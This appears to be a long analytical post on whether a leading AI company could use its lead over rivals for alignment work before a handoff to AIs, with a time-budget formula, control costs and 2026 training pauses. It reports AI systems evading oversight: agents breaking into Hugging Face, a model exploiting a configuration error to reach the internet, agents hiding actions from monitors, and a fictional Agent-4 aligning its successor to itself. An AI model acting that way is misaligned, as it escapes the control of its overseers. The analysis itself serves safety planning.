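A company that uses its whole lead for alignment research and neglects security could lose the remaining months in a day if a rival steals its weights or methods. Security is the only protection against such a sudden loss. The company can limit who has access to the weights, watch for large transfers of data and keep its best methods to a small group. It can also cut off customers who seem to be collecting the model's answers to train another model. The benefit of these measures is hard to see because a successful defence leaves the lead unchanged.

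In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. A company with more compute can run more experiments and train larger models, which is why Epoch considers compute the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. Export controls are meant to preserve this advantage by denying Chinese companies the best American chips.

There are signs that export controls are hurting Chinese AI developers. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could increase China's lag to as much as nine months. That would add about two and a half months to the December estimate by 80,000 Hours, a large gain for a company that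 has to carry out its whole plan during the lead.

But the controls have limits. America has about 16 times China's computing power and still leads by only about half a year. Chinese companies can rent chips through the cloud or smuggle them, and China may eventually make good enough chips itself. Epoch thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is much less sure about later years.

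Export controls also don't slow down other American companies. The leader's nearest rival may be one of them, less than two months behind and with access to the same chips. The leader can use a half-year lead over China for safety work only if the American companies near the front slow down together, or if the others keep their models under control without slowing down.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes this kind of assumption when he writes that democracies can safely slow AI development only by the length of American companies' lead over China and other authoritarian states. Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, quotes him in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. On a trip to Washington, several people told her that the United States should widen its lead so that it could slow down more comfortably. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear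 answer.

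## How much time the strategy needs

Whether a lead is long enough depends on how much safety work the company has to finish and how much of that work AIs can speed up. Nobody can measure either quantity yet, but a rough calculation still shows which unknowns matter most and rules out some leads that sound long enough.

### A time budget

The calculation uses four quantities:

- **W** is the work the company has to finish, in the number of months its staff would need without AI.
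- **h** is the share of that work that AIs cannot accelerate.
- **s** is the speed-up on the rest.
- **c** is the share of the AIs' output that the company loses to control and checking. Monitors block some useful actions, for example, and reviewers throw out results they cannot verify.

The time the company needs is then

**T = W × [h + (1 − h) / (s × (1 − c))]**

Inside the brackets, h is the part of the work that goes at human pace. The fraction covers the rest, which goes at whatever speed-up remains after control and checking. Computer scientists use the same reasoning, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program can run when extra processors help with only some of its steps.

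Suppose, for illustration, that the company has 36 months of work to do at human pace (W = 36). AIs can speed up all but a tenth of it (h = 0.1) and work ten times as fast as people (s = 10), but the company loses 30 percent of their output (c = 0.3). The tenth that AIs cannot speed up takes 3.6 months. After that loss, AIs do the other 32.4 months of work at seven times human pace, which takes 4.6 months. The total is about 8.2 months.

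If AIs cannot speed up 30 percent of the work, the total rises to 14.4 months. With h back at 0.1, the company still needs 3.6 months even if the speed-up is unlimited. A company that is four months ahead and wants to keep one month in reserve has only three months for the work, so it cannot finish in time however fast its AIs are.

The table gives the months needed for the same 36 months of work, still with 30 percent of the AIs' output lost.

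| Share that AIs cannot speed up | Speed-up of 3 | Speed-up of 10 | Speed-up of 50 | Unlimited speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 18.1 | 6.7 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 10 percent | 19.0 | 8.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 30 percent | 22.8 | 14.4 | 11.5 | 10.8 |

If the AIs are slow, the share of the work done by humans has little effect on the total time, because everything takes a long time anyway. If they work 50 times as fast as people, that share largely determines the total time, and raising it from 5 to 30 percent makes the work take four times as long.

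The formula may overestimate the time needed because it adds the human part to the AI part, as if the two could not overlap. If they overlapped completely, the first example would take 4.6 months, the length of the longer part. Some overlap is realistic, though people often have to wait for results before they can judge them. The formula may also underestimate the time because it assumes that the company knows how much work there is and never has to start again. If there are six years of work instead of three, the company needs 16.5 months.

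### What AIs cannot hurry

Human judgement probably makes up much of h. Before a handoff, people have to decide whether the evidence shows that the AIs are trustworthy, because a company can't leave that decision to the AIs it is judging. They have to read the results, understand them and argue about what they imply. Extra AI labour can give them better summaries, but also more to read.

Long training runs belong in h as well. A small experiment may finish in half an hour, but the company may have to train a frontier model with a new method to find out whether the method keeps such a model honest. If that run takes two months and the first attempt fails, two attempts take four months, which is more than the whole human-pace share in the first example. AI researchers could design a test that needs less compute or make the training code more efficient, but they can't give the company more chips.

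How much this matters depends on how heavily safety research relies on computing power. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, another writer's summary of Greenblatt and Larsen's plan, describes research as the product of labour, computing power and judgement. It predicts that extra labour will help safety research relatively more than capability research, which depends more on computing power. If so, waiting for chips may be a smaller part of h than waiting for people.

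Institutional decisions also take time. A board may have to approve a pause, and a government may have to decide whether to support it. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of the AI safety think tank CeSIA, argues that AI will not by default speed up agreement, because people reach consensus through repeated contact with one another. CeSIA deliberated for two weeks over whether to sign one joint letter, then declined. Decisions like these could easily take up one month of a company's three-month pause.

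A company can shrink h by letting AIs make more of the judgements, but it may then be relying on them more than the evidence justifies. The scenario *AI 2027* contains an extreme case. As a commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* recalls it, an AI called Agent-4 did about ten years' worth of alignment work in two months. That is a 60-fold speed-up overall, which is possible only if h is below 1.7 percent. Agent-4 could work that fast because it was aligning its successor to itself and did not have to convince any humans. A company that wants its successor models aligned with people has to keep people in the process, which slows the work.

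### What control costs

In the first example, control and checking add about 1.4 months, so the work takes 8.2 months instead of 6.8. This is a modest delay in return for protection against a scheming model, but it grows steeply if the restrictions get heavier. If the company lost 60 percent of the AIs' output, it would need 11.7 months. If it lost 90 percent, the AIs would work no faster than the staff they were helping, and the company would need the full three years.

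The roadmap discusses dropping control early to save resources for later handoff work. It treats this as a defensible gamble for a company in a desperate position, especially if most of the difficulty of a safe handoff is avoiding schemers.

The budget makes the gamble of dropping control look less attractive. The company would still need to check for honest mistakes, so c would fall but not to zero. If half of the 30 percent loss came from ordinary checking, the company would save less than a month. That could matter to a company with a two-month lead, but such a company couldn't fit three years of work into its lead anyway. The saving would be larger if the restrictions were much more burdensome than in this example.

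So far c has been a constant, which probably overstates how much fast AIs help. Human reviewers don't read faster when AIs write faster. Suppose they can keep up with AI work only up to five times human pace. An AI that works ten times as fast as a human then loses half its output, and one that works 50 times as fast loses 90 percent. The company needs about 10.1 months in both cases, so the faster AI saves no time. Open-source maintainers met the same limit in 2026, when AI models reported flaws much faster than the maintainers could fix them.

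### How fast safety research might go

The first example assumes that AIs speed up the part of the work they can accelerate by a factor of ten. The company as a whole works 4.4 times as fast as it would without AI, because humans still do some of the work and control measures reduce the gains. Greenblatt's own forecast for the period before the pause is lower. He estimates that safety research will go about three times as fast, on average, while AIs go from tripling the productivity of AI research labour to multiplying it by 15. At that average speed, all 36 months of work would take the company a year.

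He expects safety research to speed up less than AI research in general because it is more confused and its results are harder to verify. In one estimate, he calculates the speed-up in safety research by raising the speed-up in AI research to the power of 0.6. If AI research became three times faster, safety research would become about 1.9 times faster. If AI research became fifteen times faster, safety research would become about 5.1 times faster.

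The same rule gives a rough estimate for the level where the company would pause. Larsen gives a range of 5 to 100 for the speed-up in AI research at that level, which would correspond to a speed-up of 2.6 to 16 for safety research. The company would then need between just over two months and almost 14 months to do the same three years of work. Greenblatt expects safety research to fall slightly further behind once AIs pass superhuman coding, so the faster end is optimistic. The uncertainty about the speed-up alone is about as wide as the range of leads a company might have.

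### Starting before the pause

A company can shorten the pause by doing some of the 36 months of work beforehand. If it finishes 12 months' worth and the rest has the same mix of tasks, W falls to 24 and the pause needs to last only 5.5 months.

The length of the pause depends more on which work the staff do early than on how much they do. Doing a month of work early shortens the pause by a month if only people can do that work, but by only about four days if AIs could later do it at seven times human pace. If the 12 months of early work all goes to tasks that AIs could have accelerated, the pause still lasts 6.5 months. If the staff first finish all the work that only people can do and then spend the remaining time on other tasks, the pause lasts 3.4 months.

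Staff should therefore start with the slow human work, such as agreeing on what evidence would justify a handoff and deciding who can order a pause. They could also start early on test environments, since the roadmap expects building them to be a substantial part, and possibly most, of the difficulty of its main research methods.

Companies have also left some known work undone. According to *The current bottleneck*, the organisation SaferAI gave Anthropic the highest overall score of any AI company, 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices already used in the industry would score 59 percent. These scores don't convert into months, but they suggest that a company could reduce W now without waiting for new discoveries.

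Early safety work uses staff and computers that could have increased the lead. It also depends on methods developed on weaker models working on stronger ones. Some of the most important judgements can't be made early, because nobody can decide whether a particular model is trustworthy before it exists.

### Slowing down without stopping

If a leader develops its models at half its rival's pace instead of stopping, the rival takes twice as long to catch up. A six-month lead then lasts a year, assuming the rival's pace doesn't change.

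In exchange, the leader has to control stronger models. By the time the rival catches up, the leader's models have advanced by as much as the original gap between the two companies. In the six-month case, a company that begins to slow down near the limit of what it can control would cross that limit well before the year was over.

Capability work also takes labour away from safety. If it uses half of the AIs' computing power and this halves their speed-up on safety work from ten to five, the first example takes 12.9 months instead of 8.2. A company with a seven-month lead would run out of time if it stopped capability work completely, but continuing at half pace would give it 14 months, which is enough to finish.

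The extra time doesn't help against a careless rival that would already be dangerous at the capability level where the slowdown began. The company still has only seven months before that danger appears, and it has spent part of them on capability work.

### Plans A to E

The time available depends partly on how many people want to make AI safe and how much power they have. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorts the possibilities into five plans, from the most political will to the least.

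| Plan | Who tries to provide the time | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years |
| B | The US government | One to three years |
| C | The leading AI company | Two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | Little or no lead |
| E | Almost nobody | Little or no lead |

Under Plan C, a company spends its own lead of two to nine months on misalignment work and aims for a rapid handoff, which may be "janky". Under Plan D, a small team with limited computing power tries to extract useful research from the models and prepare a handoff that is at least plausibly safe. *The current bottleneck* describes Plan D as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to get safety measures into use. Plan E has almost no dedicated effort, so the priority is to create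 more political will.

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. *The current bottleneck* gives his figure for Plan D as about 45 percent. These are a well-informed researcher's judgements rather than the results of a formula, and nobody can test them with repeated trials.

His estimates have also changed. *The current bottleneck* reports that his newer numbers, for *AI 2040*, put the risk at about 19 percent under Plan A and still about 45 percent under Plan D. By these numbers, moving from D to A would cut the risk by about 58 percent, compared with about 84 percent in his earlier estimate, and even that requires a nearly ideal version of Plan A. The estimates are more informative about whether the move lowers risk than about how much it does.

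Plan A and Plan D differ not only in the time available but also in how many people work on safety, how much computing power they have, and whether rivals follow the same rules, so the figures don't measure the value of extra months alone. A company whose leaders ignored the safety team wouldn't bring the risk down to Plan A's level even with ten years.

The time budget can at least show how much work would fit within each plan's lead. The first example needs 8.2 months, or 9.2 with one month in reserve, which is slightly longer than the longest lead in Plan C's range. The shortest lead in that range is two months, which leaves time for about four and a half months' worth of work if one month is kept in reserve. Every lead in Plan B's range is long enough for the example, and also for the version with a larger human share unless the lead is close to one year. Under Plan A, people would have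 time to do 36 months of work three times over without any help from AI.

Greenblatt nevertheless concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D. This makes sense if the better plans are unlikely to happen, since a company can't carry out a plan that needs a treaty if there is no treaty. *The current bottleneck* objects that his framework treats political will as fixed, when people could try to change it.

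The roadmap partly answers this objection by having the company use some of its AI labour to gain time. AIs could prepare demonstrations of the danger, help a government stop dangerous technology from spreading, or earn money for such efforts. In the first example, moving a tenth of the AIs' labour from safety research to this work delays the research by about two weeks. The delay would be well worth it if the work had a good chance of turning Plan C into Plan B. However, officials still have to agree, and AI speeds up their part of the process least.

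### Keeping some of the lead

Greenblatt and Larsen assume a lead of one to 12 months in their roadmap, the more detailed version of Plan C. The top two models on Epoch's index in September 2026 were less than two months apart, so the lower end of that range may be more realistic for a company whose nearest rival is American.

The roadmap also assumes that the leader takes the risk of an AI takeover seriously enough to slow down for several months, but is inclined to keep going and will accept a large chance of takeover to improve its chances of winning. The same plan would fit a government that wanted to reduce the risk as much as possible without losing to China or sabotaging Chinese projects.

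The company should keep some of its lead for after the handoff, because the AIs that take over will face the same rivals. They will need time either to keep building more capable successors that remain aligned while staying ahead of competitors, or to find a way to hold those competitors back. If the company hands over just as a reckless rival catches up, its AIs will have to take the same shortcuts as the rival or fall behind.

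How long a reserve of lead time lasts depends on the alignment tax, the extra cost or delay of building AIs safely. Suppose the company hands over to its AIs with one month of its lead left, measured at the rival's pace, and caution makes them advance 20 percent more slowly than the rival. The rival gains a fifth of a month on them every month, so it catches up after five months. If caution halves their speed, it catches up after two. A one-month reserve could therefore be adequate if safe methods slow the AIs only slightly, but almost useless if they slow them a lot.

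The roadmap gives no fixed length for the pause. It compares how much another month would improve the handoff, including by lowering the chance of handing over to scheming models, with the greater risk that a rival overtakes the company. The case for a longer pause is stronger if the models show signs of scheming or preparations are taking longer than expected, and weaker if the company has a strong competitor.

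Both kinds of news can arrive together. A company might find in the third month that its models have been hiding something, and learn in the fourth that its rival is closer than it thought. The discovery about the models adds to W, and the rival keeps advancing while the company deals with it. A plan that only just fit the expected lead would then run out of time.

Greenblatt and Larsen think misaligned takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows their plan, partly because the plan tells the company to proceed at substantial risk when waiting seems more dangerous.

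Their view is hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's figure of 45 percent for Plan D. Plan C involves more effort and time than Plan D, so its risk should be lower. The explanation could be that a takeover is the most likely of several outcomes without being more likely than not, or that Larsen is more pessimistic than Greenblatt. A company's board would want to know which explanation is right before agreeing to the plan.

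### Why the estimates differ

Published plans allow for very different amounts of time. Karnofsky gave his imaginary company Magma six months to two years, and OpenAI's superalignment team gave itself four years. The deal in *AI 2040* would provide many years. These figures mostly describe how much time a plan would get. They don't show that the work would fit in that time, so they are poor evidence of how much time the strategy needs.

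The plans also have different endpoints. Redwood Research plans for a handoff to AIs that can do the remaining work themselves, so humans only need to do the work before the handoff. A company that wanted people to completely solve the alignment of superintelligence would have to do far more.

Any estimate of the lead required should specify the end state the developer is trying to reach and argue that it is acceptable. Six months may be plenty of time to build a better monitoring system but far too little to develop a complete theory of alignment. A reader of *The Checklist*, an outline of what success in AI safety would involve, complained that its final state was unclear. As far as the reader could tell, the developer would solve alignment for AIs well above human level and then hand things over to the government. The reader wanted the end state made explicit and defended before judging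 whether the earlier steps would lead there.

Instead of handing off to AIs, people could try to emulate human brains in computers, so that minds derived from humans could make the difficult judgements at AI speed. The roadmap's estimate, made with very low confidence, is that this would take three to five years even with powerful AIs, an enormous budget and perhaps government powers. It describes the idea as very hard under Plan B and almost hopeless under Plan C. A company that rejects handoff because it distrusts AI judgement may therefore need years, rather than the months required for the handoff plan.

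The estimate also depends on the standard of proof. *Ten people on the inside* describes a "safety case" regime, in which every developer would use safeguards good enough to make the total risk from AI minimal. Its author thinks developers probably won't hold themselves to this standard under competitive pressure. Plan C has a lower standard. A company can always make the work fit its lead by requiring less evidence, so a short estimate may reflect the length of the lead more than what safety requires.

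More time also lets people do work that a faster model can't do for them. In *AI 2027*, the commenter's ten years of research happen inside a computer in two months. Under Plan A, many people would have access to roughly human-level AIs for years. A contributor to *AI 2040* hopes this would let them make progress on the AIs' philosophical competence. People could get to know the AIs, disagree about them and change their minds. Those who think alignment depends on this kind of understanding will set h high and want a lead of years, while those who think it is mostly engineering can set h near zero and settle for a few months.

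Buck Shlegeris has moved towards the engineering view. *The current bottleneck* quotes him as saying that five years ago he thought resolving misalignment would take some really deep insights. He now thinks people know of about 40 measures, none apparently very hard, that would probably remove much of the problem. This is an argument for a small W, at least for the models that come before superintelligence. But over the same period he became much more pessimistic about how many of these measures AI companies have the time or willingness to carry out.

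## Whether a leading developer would spend its lead on safety

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training over safety concerns, which provides some evidence about whether a leading company would slow down. Each stoppage lasted days or weeks, and the companies used most of the time to improve security. The strategy requires months of slower development, with much of that time spent on alignment.

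### Four decisions and who can block them

Before a company can choose to spend its lead on safety, it has to know that it is ahead. It can test its own unreleased models but not its rivals', so rivals can prevent it from knowing by keeping their best models secret. An executive who wants to keep developing more capable models can always argue that another company may have a better one it has not released.

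The company also has to recognise when to slow down. Safety staff can report alarming test results, but executives can decide that the results don't justify slowing down. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic has never set out clearly how it would decide to halt. The post also says that Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, are weak and open to investors' influence. If that is right, nobody inside the company could reliably overrule a chief executive who wanted to keep going.

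Altman has admitted that the industry's older safety policies focused too much on the release of finished models and too little on their development, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. A company following such a policy might not realise that it should have delayed training a model until it had already trained it. OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the risk is acceptable, before any large run of reinforcement learning that it expects to make a model much more capable.

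The third decision is to accept lost revenue and a weaker position, which investors, customers and governments can all resist. Roughly 40 percent of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, after warning in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Altman ruled out listing OpenAI in 2026, calling the idea "ill-advised" because of growing safety concerns, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI rules out IPO this year* (2026). Governments can also push developers to be less cautious. In February the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei to roll back Anthropic's safeguards or risk losing a $200 million Pentagon contract, according to Enterprise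 AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*.

Companies have too little reason to slow down because they pay for a delay themselves, while everyone shares the benefit. Safe superintelligence might prevent many ordinary deaths and other catastrophes, so delaying it by a year would do real harm. Even so, Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calculates that a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. His calculation assumes that everyone slows down together and that nothing else goes wrong. It is a good argument for humanity to wait, but a company's shareholders would be considering the sales lost during that year.

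Finally, the leading developer has to move staff and computing power to safety work. The managers who would lose them can delay the transfer or quietly keep the best people. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites reporting that OpenAI never gave its superalignment team the computing power that the company's leaders had publicly promised. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024.

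### From promises to conditions

The 2024 plan, as Chan remembered it, included voluntary commitments called responsible scaling policies, which tied a halt in development to concrete test results. In the second part of *Have we already lost?*, he writes that many companies' policies never mention ending a model's deployment. He also thinks it plausible that xAI had already violated its policy by early 2026. These are good reasons to discount the commitments, since a company that breaks one faces no obvious penalty.

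Anthropic's policy had been the strictest, but in February 2026 the company made pausing depend on its position in the race. Under the revised policy, if Anthropic has a significant lead, it should delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until the lead is gone. Without a significant lead, it no longer promises to pause unilaterally. Anthropic said the revision separated what it could achieve alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. Enterprise AI World quotes Chris Painter, policy director at the evaluation group METR, as saying the change showed Anthropic shifting into "triage mode".

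As written, the new rule is close to the strategy of spending a lead on safety, but Anthropic could avoid following it because the company judges for itself whether its lead is significant. In September the two best public models were less than two months apart on Epoch's index, a gap too small to measure reliably. Anthropic could honestly have concluded that it had no lead to spend. A less honest company could claim the same even if its lead were much larger.

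In June, both leading companies were still looking to others for a slowdown. Anthropic wanted a way to slow or pause development, and OpenAI said that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, should set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Within about two months, both had stopped some training without waiting for others to act.

### The stoppages of 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. The pause came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and early tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold, and its later post *Path to Astra* dates the restart to 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI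 scaling risks* (2026) suggests this was the first time a leading company had publicly slowed a model because of hacking concerns.

OpenAI used the time mainly to isolate its research systems from the internet, attack its own defences and monitor more of its models' activity. It also did some alignment work, extending its alignment training to more stages of development and moving safety and alignment experiments into the new, secure systems first. The company said that the work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring now takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. That continuing expense may be a better sign of commitment than the fortnight's pause. However, Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued throughout.

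OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time it stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI set teams of agents to try to break out of its research systems, and that they found routes to the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws before restarting on 1 October. OpenAI used controlled AI models for safety work here, much as the strategy proposes, but the work was meant to contain models and did little to make their aims more trustworthy.

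In an earlier pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found a way for OpenAI's agents to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

On 28 September, during the second pause, news broke that OpenAI was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour, according to a timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI had already paid to train the model, so it gave up sales and some prestige. This is good evidence that OpenAI will lose money over misalignment it can see, but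 weaker evidence that it would spend its lead on safety. A company can shelve one model while training the next, and OpenAI did not announce a fixed period of alignment work in place of the release.

Anthropic's summer pause also followed security failures. The company stopped some training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, one of them in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Nolan (2026). It wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the closed environments in which its models train. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, gave some of its pretraining researchers security work, and stopped developing new product features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the reassigned teams had to meet set security criteria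 before they could finish. OpenAI similarly paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Both companies can evidently redirect staff quickly when their leaders want to.

The strongest evidence so far came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge dataset. He said no incident had caused the delay and Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security before starting. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers had already moved from capability work to safeguards, monitoring and related teams, and more than 100 other employees were to follow.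 Smaller-scale research continued. Amodei said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic will decide when the work is good enough. It adds that the company's October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and explained it as a way to protect the model's weights from theft. The author still believes there was some delay, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The earlier explanation suggests that security was at least as important a reason as alignment.

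Six weeks is also too little time to finish the work. In the earlier time budget, a company at the pause level works 4.4 times as fast as it would without AI, so in six weeks it would complete about six of the 36 months of work, even if it did nothing else.

METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If Anthropic stopped all development for six weeks of a year and kept up that speed for the other 46, it would still make as much progress as in 92 weeks at its old pace.

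Anthropic has given up more time by withholding a model from customers. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that holding back Mythos from February to June had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But the delay went to protecting software from attack, and Anthropic kept developing new models.

Both companies have shown they will accept weeks of delay after a security failure, and Anthropic has also accepted a delay of at least six weeks when no security failure had occurred. Neither has yet reduced capability work for several months and spent that time mainly on alignment.

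### An extra year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody gave them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

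He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He argued that slowing down now could gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels, and that researchers could use that time to greatly reduce the risk. He wanted them to spend it on alignment, better testing, more careful operations, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

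Amodei's plan has three steps: companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic countries coordinate their companies' pace, and governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first, and Amodei was not proposing that it spend a year of its own lead. An extra year or two is far more than America's lead over China, which is about six and a half months. According to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, Amodei would try to lengthen that lead by restricting chip exports and preventing the theft and distillation of models. Unless those measures more than doubled the lead, the plan would need China to slow down too.

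Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators as well. He said that pacing didn't mean stopping, but that progress should be slower than it could be. Amodei thought that companies could not coordinate their pace without an exemption from antitrust rules, which forbid some agreements between competitors. OpenAI had asked lawmakers about the same problem, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026), but Altman said that companies could begin without an exemption. He is right that each company can improve its own precautions, but a joint limit on speed may be illegal, and that limit is what would let a company slow down without losing its place.

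Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, noting that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported in September. President Trump rejected a slowdown outright, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In China, the state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The Trump administration has since encouraged companies to police themselves, so the second and third steps have little official support.

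More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have also signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown. The letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would, among other measures, require every leading AI company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, during which it may use the model for safety work but not for capability research. Safety researchers therefore get the best model first, which reverses the usual order. But Anthropic decides which work counts as safety, and its wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei proposes.

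A regulator could instead limit risk directly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that outside assessors could enforce a ceiling, for example an existential risk of less than 1 percent a month. That ceiling would still allow a risk of about 11 percent over a year, but it would take the decision away from the people who lose money by slowing down.

### Racing now to slow down later

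A company that can't count on others to slow down may decide to pull ahead while models are still fairly safe, then use its lead to slow down when AI labour is most useful. Chan describes making Anthropic win as the main way to gain room for safer but less competitive methods. He also worries that money and status could distort the company's judgement, and it will have more of both to lose once it is ahead.

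Amodei says that Anthropic wants to set a good example that competitors feel pressure to follow, which he calls a race to the top, rather than rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He admits that this works better when Anthropic is ahead and that "being ahead also accelerates the field." Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's racing leads others to race too, even though by Amodei's own account it could set a good example from second place.

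Every company that trusts itself more than its rivals has the same incentive. Carlsmith points out that if they all race to build a lead they can later spend on safety, none may end up with much of a lead.

But he doubts that racing is always the rational choice. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50 percent if one country rushes to superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush has a reason to rush too. If it expects the rival to hold back, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk, and winning might not be worth that. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, each side here may do best by copying the other, so a believable promise to slow down could change what both do. The argument fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger, because that side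 will rush anyway.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum criticise nations for racing to develop AI, but one of their arguments applies just as well to companies. If AI development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of models for safety work before the next one replaces it. They will have done less of this work by the time models reach any given level of danger.

The best reply is that a month of safety research with strong models may achieve as much as several months with weak ones. Suppose development would take 24 months to reach the level where a company wants to pause, and that racing halves this time but gives the company a six-month lead, which it uses to pause. Racing removes 12 months of work with weaker models. If those models make safety research 1.5 times as fast, the company loses 18 months' worth of work at human pace. During the pause it works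 4.4 times as fast, as in the earlier time budget, so it gains about 26 months' worth, which is more than it lost.

The result depends on the company both getting the lead and using it for safety. With a two-month lead, the pause would produce only about nine months' worth of work, half of what was lost by racing. Even if the possible lead were six months, the company would need roughly a two-in-three chance of winning it and using all of it for safety to make up for that loss. The 2026 stoppages don't justify that much confidence.

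The example may overstate the harm of racing, because one company can't double the whole field's speed. If its rivals would have gone just as fast anyway, safety researchers lose less time to its haste. On the other hand, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing weakens the ability to stop, on which much safety research depends. A test that finds a dangerous model is of little use if competition prevents the company from holding the model back, and control methods work only up to some level of capability.

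The Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that companies don't need stronger models to study alignment. *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book by two of the institute's leaders, says that existing models offer enough material for decades of research. Researchers still can't fully explain why Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, or why newer models sometimes cheat and hide it. It concludes that anyone still pushing ahead was never doing so just to solve alignment. Amodei partly agrees about the material, calling current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

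Supporters of racing can reply that findings from weak models may not hold for strong ones, and that a stronger model can do the research itself. If human researchers need decades to understand today's models, a company with a six-month lead needs faster labour. This answers the institute's point about material well, but it doesn't show that companies must race to get useful labour. In Chen's experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 already made progress on known alignment failures. A company could give such models much more of its computing power now, whether or not it is ahead. Anthropic gave safety research only about 6 percent of its research computing in its sample week in July.

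## What follows if rivals catch up first

A company can use its lead well and still be halfway through its safety work when a rival catches up. An AI catastrophe would harm everyone, whichever company's model caused it, so the company would still be at risk even if it controlled its own models well.

### Combining the company's risk with everyone else's

Let p_own be the chance that the company's own models cause a catastrophe over some period, and p_out the chance that an outside system does. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

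**Total risk = 1 − (1 − p_own) × (1 − p_out)**

Each bracket is the chance that one source causes no catastrophe, so their product is the chance of getting through both.

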